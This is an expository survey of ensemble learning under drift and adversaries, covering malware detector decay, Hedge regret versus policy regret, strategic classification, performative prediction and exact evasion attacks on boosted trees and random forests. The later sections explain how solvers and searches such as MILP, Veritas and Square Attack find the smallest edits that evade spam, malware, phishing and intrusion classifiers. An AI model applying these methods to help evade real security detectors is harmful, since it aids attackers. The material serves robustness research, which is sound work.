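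Some of the benefit of immediate labels has little to do with learning. On the forest cover data, repeating the previous example's label was right 91.4 percent of the time, more often than any of the models. The figures for the forest trained once also exaggerate the harm from drift, because a forest trained on 100 examples would be weak even on stationary data.

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it detects drift. Most of the successful alternatives to the adaptive forest were also forests, so the results support using ensembles on drifting data but cast doubt on whether the detectors help. Assis and colleagues tested stream ensembles on 37 data sets and got compatible results. The ensembles reacted to drift in very similar ways, and the choice of tree made little difference on artificial streams.

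### Malware detectors over time

Malware is a harder case because the people who write it want to avoid detection. Researchers usually score malware detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two kinds of bias commonly inflate the published F1 scores for Android malware detection, which reach 0.99. They built a tool to evaluate detectors without these biases and applied it to three published detectors and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

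The first is temporal bias. If researchers split several years of apps at random, the detector can train on an app from December and then be tested on a close relative from the previous January. No real detector can train on future malware, so the test is easier than actual use. In a fair test, the detector trains on earlier apps and is tested on later ones.

The second is spatial bias, an unrealistic mix of classes. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of malware and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.94 if half of the test apps are malware, but 0.87 if a tenth are, because a larger share of its alarms are then false.

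More recent data show how large the effect of time can be. For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test them on the same period, and then tested the unchanged detectors on later years. LightGBM and XGBoost are ensembles of gradient-boosted trees. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with the share of malware missed in brackets.

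| Test apps | LightGBM | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5 (1.7%) | 97.1 (2.2%) | 97.2 (2.5%) |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 (50.5%) | 55.8 (53.8%) | 56.6 (52.0%) |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 (64.1%) | 42.8 (68.1%) | 47.6 (64.4%) |

The boosted trees decayed about as much as the single neural network, so combining hundreds of trees gave no visible protection. LightGBM's rate of false alarms fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent, so an operator who watched only for complaints about false alarms would not have noticed that the detector was missing most new malware. Results varied widely around the averages from year to year, and the scores partly recovered between 2019 and 2022. About 37 percent of the data set is malware, which is higher than the 10 percent that earlier work treated as realistic. This affects F1 but not the share of malware missed.

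Combining different kinds of information about each app helped somewhat over long gaps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) described each of 858,859 apps by its code, its behaviour in a test environment and the structure of its function calls. With code features alone, LightGBM's F1 fell from 91.6 to 40.3 after a short gap and 35.7 after a long one. The best combination of the three descriptions scored 92.6 at first, 39.7 after the short gap and 47.9 after the long one. The comparison favours combinations because the paper reports whichever combination did best in each test.

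None of these detectors was updated after training, so their decay doesn't show that a regularly updated ensemble would fail as badly. But the extended edition, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

### Why a detector can't tell drift from reaction

Haque and colleagues attribute the changes in Android apps partly to new programming interfaces and developers' habits, but most of all to malware authors who adapt. One trojan, SoumniBot, scrambles the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The benchmark can't separate these causes. It also can't measure how malware authors react to the detectors under test, because the apps already existed when the researchers trained those detectors. Malware authors may have reacted to other security products, but the archive contains the same apps whichever classifier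 someone tests on it, so all of this change is drift for the tested classifier.

In live use, the source of the data can react to the classifier, and a drift detector cannot distinguish that reaction from drift that would have happened anyway. The detector receives only a sequence of examples, or of correct and incorrect predictions, and both causes can produce the same sequence. If "buy now" disappears from spam in June, the detector gives the same signal whether spammers are evading the filter or have moved on to a different product.

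To test whether messages are changing by themselves or in response to the filter, an email provider could assign senders at random to two different filters and check whether the two groups' messages start to differ. If "buy now" disappears only from messages sent through the filter that blocks it, the senders are reacting to the filter. The comparison fails if senders in the two groups share what they learn, and it requires a second filter good enough to use on real mail.

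Retraining has different consequences when data changes by itself than when someone changes it in response to the model. In the worked example, Dynamic Weighted Majority needed 1,500 examples to recover. If the rule changes by itself every 12,500 examples, the ensemble is wrong 12 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a spammer notices after 300 blocked messages that the filter has caught up, then changes the wording, and that the filter again needs 1,500 examples to recover from each change. The filter is then wrong on 1,500 of every 1,800 spam messages, or 83 percent. Each successful update prompts the next change, and a spammer who can also influence the labels can interfere with the update itself.

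## Do guarantees for adversarial data cover an adversary that reacts?

Stream ensembles fall behind a spammer who rewrites messages after every update. Another branch of theory makes no assumptions about the data, and its algorithms combine several members to do almost as well as the best of them on any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses while watching the learner. But this guarantee compares the learner with the best member only on the data the adversary actually sent, and the adversary might have sent different data to a different learner.

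### The Hedge algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm gives each member a weight and reduces that weight whenever the member errs. Freund and Schapire generalised it to Hedge, which accepts any losses between 0 and 1. With N members, Hedge runs as follows.

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its prediction.
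3. Observe every member's loss. For spam filtering, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each member's weight by β raised to the power of its loss, where β is a fixed number below 1. Return to step 2.

The learner's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the members' losses. Its regret after T rounds is its total expected loss, L, minus the total loss of the best single member, L*.

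A bound on regret follows from tracking the total weight W, much as the bound on AdaBoost's training error follows from tracking the weights on examples. Write β as exp(−η). If the learner's loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that W falls to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. After T rounds, W is at most N exp(−ηL + Tη²/8). It is also at least the weight of the best member, which is exp(−ηL*). Combining the two gives

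L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) turns the right-hand side into √(T ln N / 2).

For two members and 1,000 rounds, β is about 0.93 and the regret is at most about 19. Freund and Schapire's paper on games and boosting gives a looser bound, √(2T ln N) + ln N, which comes to 38. Over a million rounds, the sharper bound allows 589 more mistakes than the best member makes, or less than one per thousand emails.

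The derivation holds for any losses between 0 and 1, wherever they come from. The adversary may even see the weights before choosing the next email, as long as it can't predict which member the random draw will select.

### Two filters and one spammer

Suppose an email provider runs Hedge with two spam filters, A and B. A spammer knows the weights and always sends a message that the filter with more weight misses and the other catches. If the weights are equal, the spammer targets A.

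| Round | Weight share of A | Weight share of B | Filter that misses the email | Chance that the provider misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | A | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.519 | B | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | A | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.519 | B | 0.519 |

The pattern repeats, so after 1,000 emails each filter has missed 500, and the provider has missed 509 on average. The regret is 9, within the bound of 19, even though about half the spam got through. No other way of dividing the weight would have brought the expected loss below 500, because the heavier filter always has at least half the weight. A provider that always followed the heavier filter, instead of choosing at random, would have missed all 1,000.

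Regret is low here because it compares the provider only with A and B, which both also failed half the time. A rule that blocks any email flagged by either filter would have caught all of these messages, though with more false alarms, but it was not in the ensemble. Adding it would not solve the problem, because the spammer could then look for messages that pass both filters.

The comparison also leaves out how the spammer would have reacted if the provider had behaved differently. If the provider had used only filter A, A would have had all the weight, so the spammer would have beaten it 1,000 times. Hedge therefore did much better than either filter would have alone.

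### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes the adversary's reaction into account. Let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's choices, and let fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) be its loss in round t, which may depend on all its choices so far. To judge a fixed alternative y, ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with

Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y).

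The earlier choices stay as they were and only the current one changes, so the adversary reacts to one history while the learner secretly plays another. Policy regret instead compares the learner's total loss with

Σ fₜ(y, y, …, y),

the loss from choosing y all along, with the adversary reacting to that. For an oblivious adversary the two sums are equal. In the example of the two filters, if the weights count as the learner's choice, the ordinary regret is 9 and the policy regret is 509 − 1,000 = −491.

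Policy regret can also be much larger than ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. The adversary targets an option that the learner picks in the first round with some probability p above zero. It gives every option a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, it gives every option a loss of 1 if the learner's first choice was the targeted option, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing a different option would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all options have the same loss in each round.

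For example, a provider tosses a coin to choose between filters A and B for the first email. If the spammer sees A in use, they write 999 messages that neither filter can catch, but if they see B, they give up. The expected loss is about 500 messages, and always using B would have avoided it. The provider can't learn this in time because the first choice determines all the later losses.

A learner can even achieve low regret by making its alternatives look bad. Suppose one choice always provokes the adversary into assigning a loss of 1 to every choice in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that choice has ordinary regret near zero but loses almost every round.

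The proof needs an adversary that never forgets. Arora and colleagues also consider adversaries with bounded memory, whose losses depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. A cost for switching between filters is a simple case, with m = 1. Their repair makes the learner hold each choice for a batch of τ rounds and then update once, using the average loss over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the current choice, so what the learner observes is close to what that choice would have cost if it had played it all along. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

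τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but leave fewer updates, which increases the first. For an algorithm whose regret grows like √J, the best τ grows like T^(1/3) and the policy regret like T^(2/3).

Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a relative of Hedge that observes only the loss of the option it chose. With two filters, m = 1 and a million emails, the provider would keep each choice for about 47 emails, and its policy regret would be at most about 43,000, or 4 percent of the emails. With 1,000 emails the bound is about 430, which is too weak to be very useful. The assumption of bounded memory is also doubtful for spammers, who can keep a record of every message that got through.

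### Opponents with their own goals

An adversary built to maximise regret may be unrealistic. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) first shows that low ordinary regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. In its example, the learner earns ½ for repeating its choice from the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical choices, and nothing if its previous two choices differed. Always making the same choice earns 500 over 1,000 rounds, which is the best long-run strategy. But switching in any given round would have earned twice as much in that round, so ordinary regret is also about 500. The learner can keep ordinary regret low only by earning almost nothing.

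The conflict disappears if both players pursue their own rewards with learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that changing the opponent's last few moves has little effect on the algorithm's next move. Hedge and EXP3 meet both requirements. When both players use such algorithms, each player's policy regret also grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The theorem requires the opponent to react gradually as well as act in its own interest. It would cover a spammer who gradually shifts effort towards whatever has worked, but not the spammer in the two-filter example, because a small change in the weights makes that spammer switch completely from one target to the other.

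### Spam filtering as a game

Regret theory assumes little about why an adversary acts. If a filter's designer knows what the spammer wants and what each change costs the spammer, the designer can include the spammer's reaction in the model. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) takes this approach.

The filter was naive Bayes. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail, and blocks an email if the scores add up to more than a threshold. The spammer knows these numbers and looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold. If those changes cost more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the email unchanged.

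Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the classifier missed all 481. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, it missed 408.

The researchers then built a filter that anticipates the changes. For each incoming email, it estimates the probability that the spammer produced it by altering another message. It missed 93 spam messages after the spammer added words and 164 after the spammer substituted synonyms. In the first test it blocked no legitimate mail, partly because it rated unaltered messages that looked slightly like spam as unlikely to come from the spammer.

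This recovery depends on knowing the spammer's costs and strategy, and on the spammer still planning against the old filter. When the spammer and the filter took turns adapting, the anticipating filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but in the word-adding version its performance kept alternating between two levels. Words typical of legitimate mail became signs of spam once the spammer used them. The spammer then dropped them, which made them typical of legitimate mail again.

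### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who can change the input it receives. Their interests partly coincide, just as a school and a good student both benefit if the school admits the student. Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant then moves from an input x to an input x′ if this changes the output to +1 and the cost c(x, x′) is less than 2, the difference between the two outputs. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original inputs.

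Their opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict success. Suppose students from homes with more than 50 books deserve admission, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get its child admitted, but not 50. If the school publishes a threshold of 51, any family with at least two books can reach it. If it publishes a threshold of 100, only families that started with more than 50 books will reach it, and the school makes no mistakes. However, deserving families with fewer than 100 books must buy more to qualify, in some cases 49.

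Raising the threshold works because the cost is separable, meaning it is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best accuracy any published classifier could achieve. For general costs, even approximating that accuracy closely is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

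### When predictions change the data

Hardt's Contestant changes only the input. A prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to someone it considers risky, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers both cases by letting the whole data distribution depend on the model. A model with parameters θ produces a distribution D(θ), and its performative risk is its average loss on data from D(θ).

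This leads to two definitions of a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. As with the two kinds of regret, the difference is whether the data can react to an alternative model, which they can under optimality but not under stability.

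Repeated retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which this settles at a stable model. It uses three numbers:

- ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, for any parameters and any data.

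Retraining two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and every retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point.

A traffic forecast illustrates the limit. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road in minutes, and some drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so the actual delay is 30 minus ε times the forecast. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1. When ε = 0.5, successive forecasts are 0, 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75, and they converge to 20, where the forecast is correct. When ε = 1, they alternate between 0 and 30 forever. A forecast of 15 would be stable and accurate, but retraining from 0 never reaches it.

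In some cases no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. This could describe a school that helps students with a low predicted chance of graduating, if every student who gets help graduates and no one else does. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model by any method, not just simple retraining, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No efficient algorithm is known for that problem.

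Retraining can also converge to a bad model. If reactions are weak, every stable model is close to an optimal one, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst one available. For example, suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data is z = 0.8θ. Here β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.8, so retraining must converge. Each round multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ approaches zero. But the performative risk is 0.5θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

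Real data usually combine reactions to the model with the drift that stream ensembles track. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models each round's data as a mixture of a distribution that depends on the model and one that changes for outside reasons. Boosting's guarantees for generalizing from a sample to the population relied on a fixed distribution P. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves generalization bounds that allow the sample, the population or both to react to the model. In the worst case, existing users of an app behave as it predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the training data make the model look better than it is.

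### What is different about ensembles?

Most of these limits do not depend on how many models the predictor contains. The lower bound on policy regret holds for any learner, and Dalvi's spammer defeated a single naive Bayes filter. However, the condition for retraining to settle is hard to apply to tree ensembles, because it assumes that the model is a list of numbers and that the loss curves upwards in all of them. Voting weights for a fixed set of members can satisfy this condition if the loss includes a suitable penalty on large weights. Growing new trees does not satisfy it, because trees are very sensitive to small changes in the data.

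Having several models helps with stability if the learner draws one at random instead of averaging them. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider a learner that keeps every model it has deployed over T rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. If the models came from an algorithm with low regret, no single model would do better on the data that results from this random choice by more than the regret divided by T, on average. The theorem needs no assumption about how people react. Its proof uses the fact that the regret bound, like Hedge's, holds even if each loss depends on the model the learner has just chosen.

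The school example shows why drawing a prediction at random differs from averaging the predictions. Suppose the school starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains on all outcomes so far. Its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ..., approaching 1/2. Drawing from this list at random produces successes and failures about equally often, and no fixed prediction would do better on them than 1/2. But the average of the list is just below 1/2. If the school used that average for everyone, every student would get help and succeed, and retraining would push the prediction up to 1. An ensemble that averages its members is also one fixed predictor, so it can be as unstable as any single model.

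Stability still doesn't guarantee few errors. In the two-filter example, the provider could store all 1,000 of Hedge's weightings and draw one at random for each email. This mixture is very nearly stable by Farina and Perdomo's definition, since neither filter alone would do better on the spam the mixture attracts, but it still misses half of that spam. Geary and Gouk (2025) found in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that random choice can reduce errors for pairs of decision trees when gaming is neither very easy nor very hard.

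An ensemble may also help its owner notice that spammers have adapted. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes a group of classifiers that detects when its own performance may be falling and retrains itself without new human labels. On blog data, this considerably reduced the number of retrainings. Comparing predictions in this way requires more than one classifier, and it reveals a problem only when the classifiers disagree. If new spam fools all of them in the same way, the ensemble appears to be working normally.

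## How are boosted trees and random forests evaded?

A spam filter can have the largest possible vote margin and still fail when a spammer removes one phrase. For boosted trees and random forests, researchers can often calculate exactly the evasion distance, which is the size of the smallest edit that flips the decision.

### Vote margin and evasion distance

A decision stump is a tree with a single test, such as whether a feature's value is above 0.5. If 70 of 100 equally weighted stumps vote for the right label on an input and 30 vote for the wrong one, the vote margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Flipping 20 of the right votes produces a tie, so an attacker has to flip 21 to change the prediction.

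The number of features an attacker must change depends on how the stumps share them. If each stump reads a different feature, the attacker must change 21. Suppose instead there are only five features, each read by 20 stumps with different thresholds. Each stump votes for the right label if its feature's value is above its threshold, and on this input each feature is above 14 of its 20 thresholds, which again gives 70 right votes. Lowering one feature below all its thresholds flips 14 votes and leaves a majority of 56 to 44 for the right label. Lowering a second leaves 42 right votes against 58 wrong ones, so the ensemble misclassifies the input. Evasion therefore takes two feature changes instead of 21, even though the vote margin is 0.40 in both cases.

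AdaBoost chooses each stump to minimize weighted error, so it may use the same feature in many stumps. The extra stumps can raise the vote margin without increasing the number of features an attacker must change.

The result is different if the attacker can change every feature at once, but each by no more than 0.1. The attacker can then flip any correct vote whose threshold is within 0.1 of the feature's value, whether or not other stumps use the same feature. If 21 of the 70 correct votes have thresholds that close, both ensembles fail. Spreading votes over many features therefore helps only against an attacker who can change just a few of them.

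### The optimal evasion problem

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, treat evasion as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier c, an input x and a measure of distance d, the attacker looks for the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The evasion distance is the smallest possible value of d. The four measures of d give different values for the same edit, such as when an attacker changes one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4.

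| Measure | What it counts | Value for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |

L0 suits a spammer who can replace a few words completely, and L∞ suits someone who can adjust many measurements slightly. A weighted version of L0 gives each feature its own weight, for attackers who find some changes easier than others. Kantchelian and his co-authors assume the attacker knows the whole model because they want to measure the model's own worst-case robustness.

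### How hard is the search in theory?

Some versions of the problem are easy for stumps. In *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find the smallest L0 evasion by calculating how far each feature could lower the ensemble's score and changing the most damaging features first. In the example with five features, the score is 70 − 30 = 40 and each feature can lower it by 28, so changing two is enough. The L∞ version is also manageable, because changing one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this fact to compute a stump ensemble's exact worst-case error, which a training method can then try to reduce.

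Under L1 and L2, all the features share one budget. The attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross, as in a knapsack problem, because each uses a different amount of the budget and affects the score differently. Wang and colleagues prove that solving this exactly is NP-complete, even for stumps.

Trees with several questions are harder still, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score from a given tree ensemble is NP-complete, by translating the 3-SAT problem into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₀, or not x₁, or x₂".

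1. Represent each variable by a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true".
2. For each clause, build a tree that asks about its three variables. Only one path through the tree makes the clause false. In the example, it is the path with x₀ false, x₁ true and x₂ false.
3. Give the leaf at the end of that path a score of −n, where n is the number of clauses, and give every other leaf a score of 1.
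4. Add up the scores of all the trees.

With 13 clauses, each true clause adds 1 to the ensemble's score and each false one subtracts 13. An input that satisfies every clause scores 13, while one that fails any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. The score is therefore positive exactly when every clause is true, so a method that could quickly find inputs with a positive score for any tree ensemble could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

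The exact evasion distance is easy to compute for a single tree. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, and the nearest point of a box is simple to find. Wang and colleagues show that checking every leaf this way gives the exact distance in time proportional to the number of leaves, for all the measures above.

Combining trees therefore makes the evasion distance harder to compute. This hinders the owner more than the attacker, because an owner who wants a guarantee has to rule out every edit within the limit, while an attacker needs only one that works. The proof also concerns worst-case ensembles, and the distance may be much easier to compute for the ensembles that boosting produces.

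### Finding the smallest edit with a solver

Kantchelian and his co-authors translated the evasion problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that commercial solvers accept. Its constraints are linear, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. They illustrate this with one small tree and an input with x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3. The tree first tests whether x₀ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₀ < 1 and gives a score of −2 if true and 1 if false. Otherwise, it tests whether x₁ < 1 and gives −1 if true and 2 if false.

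The program has a variable for each question (p₀, p₁ and p₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no) and one for each leaf (l₁ to l₄, with 1 for the leaf the input reaches). The constraints are:

- p₁ ≤ p₀, because a number below 1 is also below 2.
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1, because an input reaches exactly one leaf.
- l₁ + l₂ = p₀, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄, so that the leaf matches the answers.
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, so that the negative score becomes zero or positive.

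The quantity to minimise is also linear in the answers. For this input, the number of changed features is 1 − p₁ + p₂, and the squared L2 distance is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. Only four cases need to be considered.

| New values | p₀, p₁, p₂ | Score | Features changed | Squared L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ = 0, x₁ = 3 (the original) | 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₀ = 1, x₁ = 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
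| x₀ = 2, x₁ = 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₀ = 2, x₁ just below 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |

Raising x₀ to 1 is the best evasion under L2. Under L0 it ties with raising x₀ to 2, since both change one feature.

A person can read the answer for a single tree off the table. In an ensemble of a thousand trees, each tree adds its own leaf variables, identical questions share one answer across trees, and the last constraint sums the scores of all the trees. The solver splits the possible answers into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better evasion than the best one found so far.

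### Handwritten digits

Kantchelian and his co-authors used this method on classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They took 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each 28 × 28 pixels, from MNIST, a standard digit dataset. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified five test images (0.25 percent), and a random forest of 80 trees misclassified four (0.20 percent). A neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel also had test errors of 0.25 percent, and two linear models had 1.5 percent.

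They then looked for the smallest change that would evade each model, using 100 test images that every model had classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four measures, and tiny changes were enough under L1 and L2. Even the linear models, which made at least six times as many test errors, were harder to evade.

The solver found the true evasion distance for the tree ensembles and the linear models. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers used an approximate search, so the true distances may be smaller than the ones it found. This may exaggerate the gap between the trees and the neural network, but it can't explain why the trees were easier to evade than the linear models.

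### Adversarial boosting

The same paper tried to make the boosted trees harder to evade by adding evasions to the training data, a method it calls adversarial boosting. In each round of boosting, the algorithm changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible. Changing so few pixels isn't enough to make a 2 look like a 6, so each altered image kept its original label. The next tree trained on both the original and altered images.

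Testing every possible change to every pixel by running all the trees again would have taken too long, so the researchers used a faster search. It follows each tree's branches from a given image and records which leaves the image could reach with one changed pixel, dropping any branch that would require a second change. The algorithm then makes the single most damaging change and repeats the process.

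After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had trained on more than 11 million altered images, though never on more than 24,000 images at once. The trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error. The final test error was 0.20 percent, slightly lower than before.

Under L0, the hardened ensemble was the most robust model tested, ahead of the support vector machine. It was so hard to evade that the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine, so the researchers stopped each search after an hour and used the best evasion found. The reported L0 distances are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed to evade the ensemble. Under L1, L2 and L∞, the hardened ensemble was considerably easier to evade than the original.

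Kantchelian and his co-authors left the explanation to later work, but the stump example suggests one. An ensemble that has to withstand changes to any 28 pixels can't rely heavily on a few of them, so it spreads its votes over many. In the stump example, spreading the votes raised the number of changes needed from two to 21, but gave no protection against someone who changes every feature slightly. If many of the new thresholds are also close to typical pixel values, small changes to every pixel would flip more votes than before.

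### Faster searches

The 2016 solver is still a common way to get exact answers, but newer methods are much faster. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which searches through combinations of leaves. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, and those leaves determine the ensemble's score. Each leaf has a box, the set of inputs that reach it, and a combination is possible if the boxes of its leaves overlap.

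Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the highest score still possible in each remaining tree, and it always extends the combination with the highest total. If the chosen leaves add up to −0.4 and the best compatible leaves in the last two trees are worth 0.2 and 0.1, no completion can score above −0.1, so none can turn a negative decision into a positive one.

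Veritas can also stop early with a useful answer. If the highest remaining estimate is below zero, no edit within the stated limit can flip the decision, which proves robustness for that input. A complete combination with a positive score gives an actual evasion. Veritas found the exact L∞ distance, and proved it was exact, in 99 percent of 1,260 searches on MNIST digits. In 59 percent of its calculations, it matched the bounds of the best earlier approximate method more than 1,000 times faster.

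*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) timed an exact solver and Veritas on random forests and XGBoost's boosted trees, with up to 10,000 inputs per data set. The exact solver searched for the smallest edit, while Veritas only had to find an edit within a preset limit.

| Data set | Solver, XGBoost | Solver, random forest | Veritas, XGBoost | Veritas, random forest |
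|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20 minutes | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Forest cover | 7.7 minutes | 5.6 hours | 6 seconds | 1.1 minutes |
| Web spam | 24 minutes | stopped at 6 hours | 26 seconds | 12.5 minutes |

On the web spam data, Veritas took less than three milliseconds per input to search the XGBoost ensemble, so the NP-completeness of the search problem offers little practical protection to ensembles of this kind. The random forests took longer to search, but that doesn't mean evading them required larger edits to the input.

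On the digit and web spam data, fewer than a tenth of the features accounted for nearly all the changes that appeared in more than 5 percent of evasions. Cascioli and colleagues used this pattern to speed up the search for evasions. Their program uses the first 500 inputs to identify which features change most often, then looks only for edits to those. On average it kept 19 percent of the features, ran 7.7 times faster and missed 6.4 percent of the evasions that a full search would have found. An attacker who has already evaded a model many times can use the same shortcut.

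### Phishing and network attacks

More recent studies test tree ensembles on the kinds of data they handle in practice, often with attackers who can't see inside the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tests attacks on XGBoost and random forests using one phishing and three network traffic data sets. Its robustness index is a model's average accuracy as the permitted change to each feature grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations, so a model that the attack never affects has an index equal to its normal accuracy.

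The table gives results for Square Attack with 150 tries per input. The attack makes random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's scores.

| Data set | XGBoost accuracy | XGBoost index | Forest accuracy | Forest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.362 | 0.977 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network) | 0.974 | 0.299 | 0.964 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network) | 0.998 | 0.460 | 0.998 | 0.482 |
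| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.438 | 0.998 | 0.492 |

A different attack, ZOO, gave XGBoost an index of 0.980 on the phishing data, which made the model look almost impossible to fool only because the attack failed. ZOO changes a feature very slightly and measures how the score responds. In a tree ensemble, such a small change usually leaves the input in the same leaf of every tree, so the score stays the same and ZOO can't determine which way to change the feature. Giving ZOO more queries didn't help on this data set. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness.

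Rajhans and Khawarev also tried to harden the models by adding altered examples from Square Attack, equal to a quarter of the training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and its normal accuracy fell by only 0.001, but the random forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. On UNSW-NB15 both models improved, though the forest reached only 0.340.

The gain for XGBoost is large, but 0.755 is an upper limit on its robustness, since a more thorough search might find evasions that 150 random tries missed. All the attacks in the study limited how much any one feature could change, so they couldn't reveal the side effect that adversarial boosting had in 2016, when protecting the ensemble under one measure weakened it under others.

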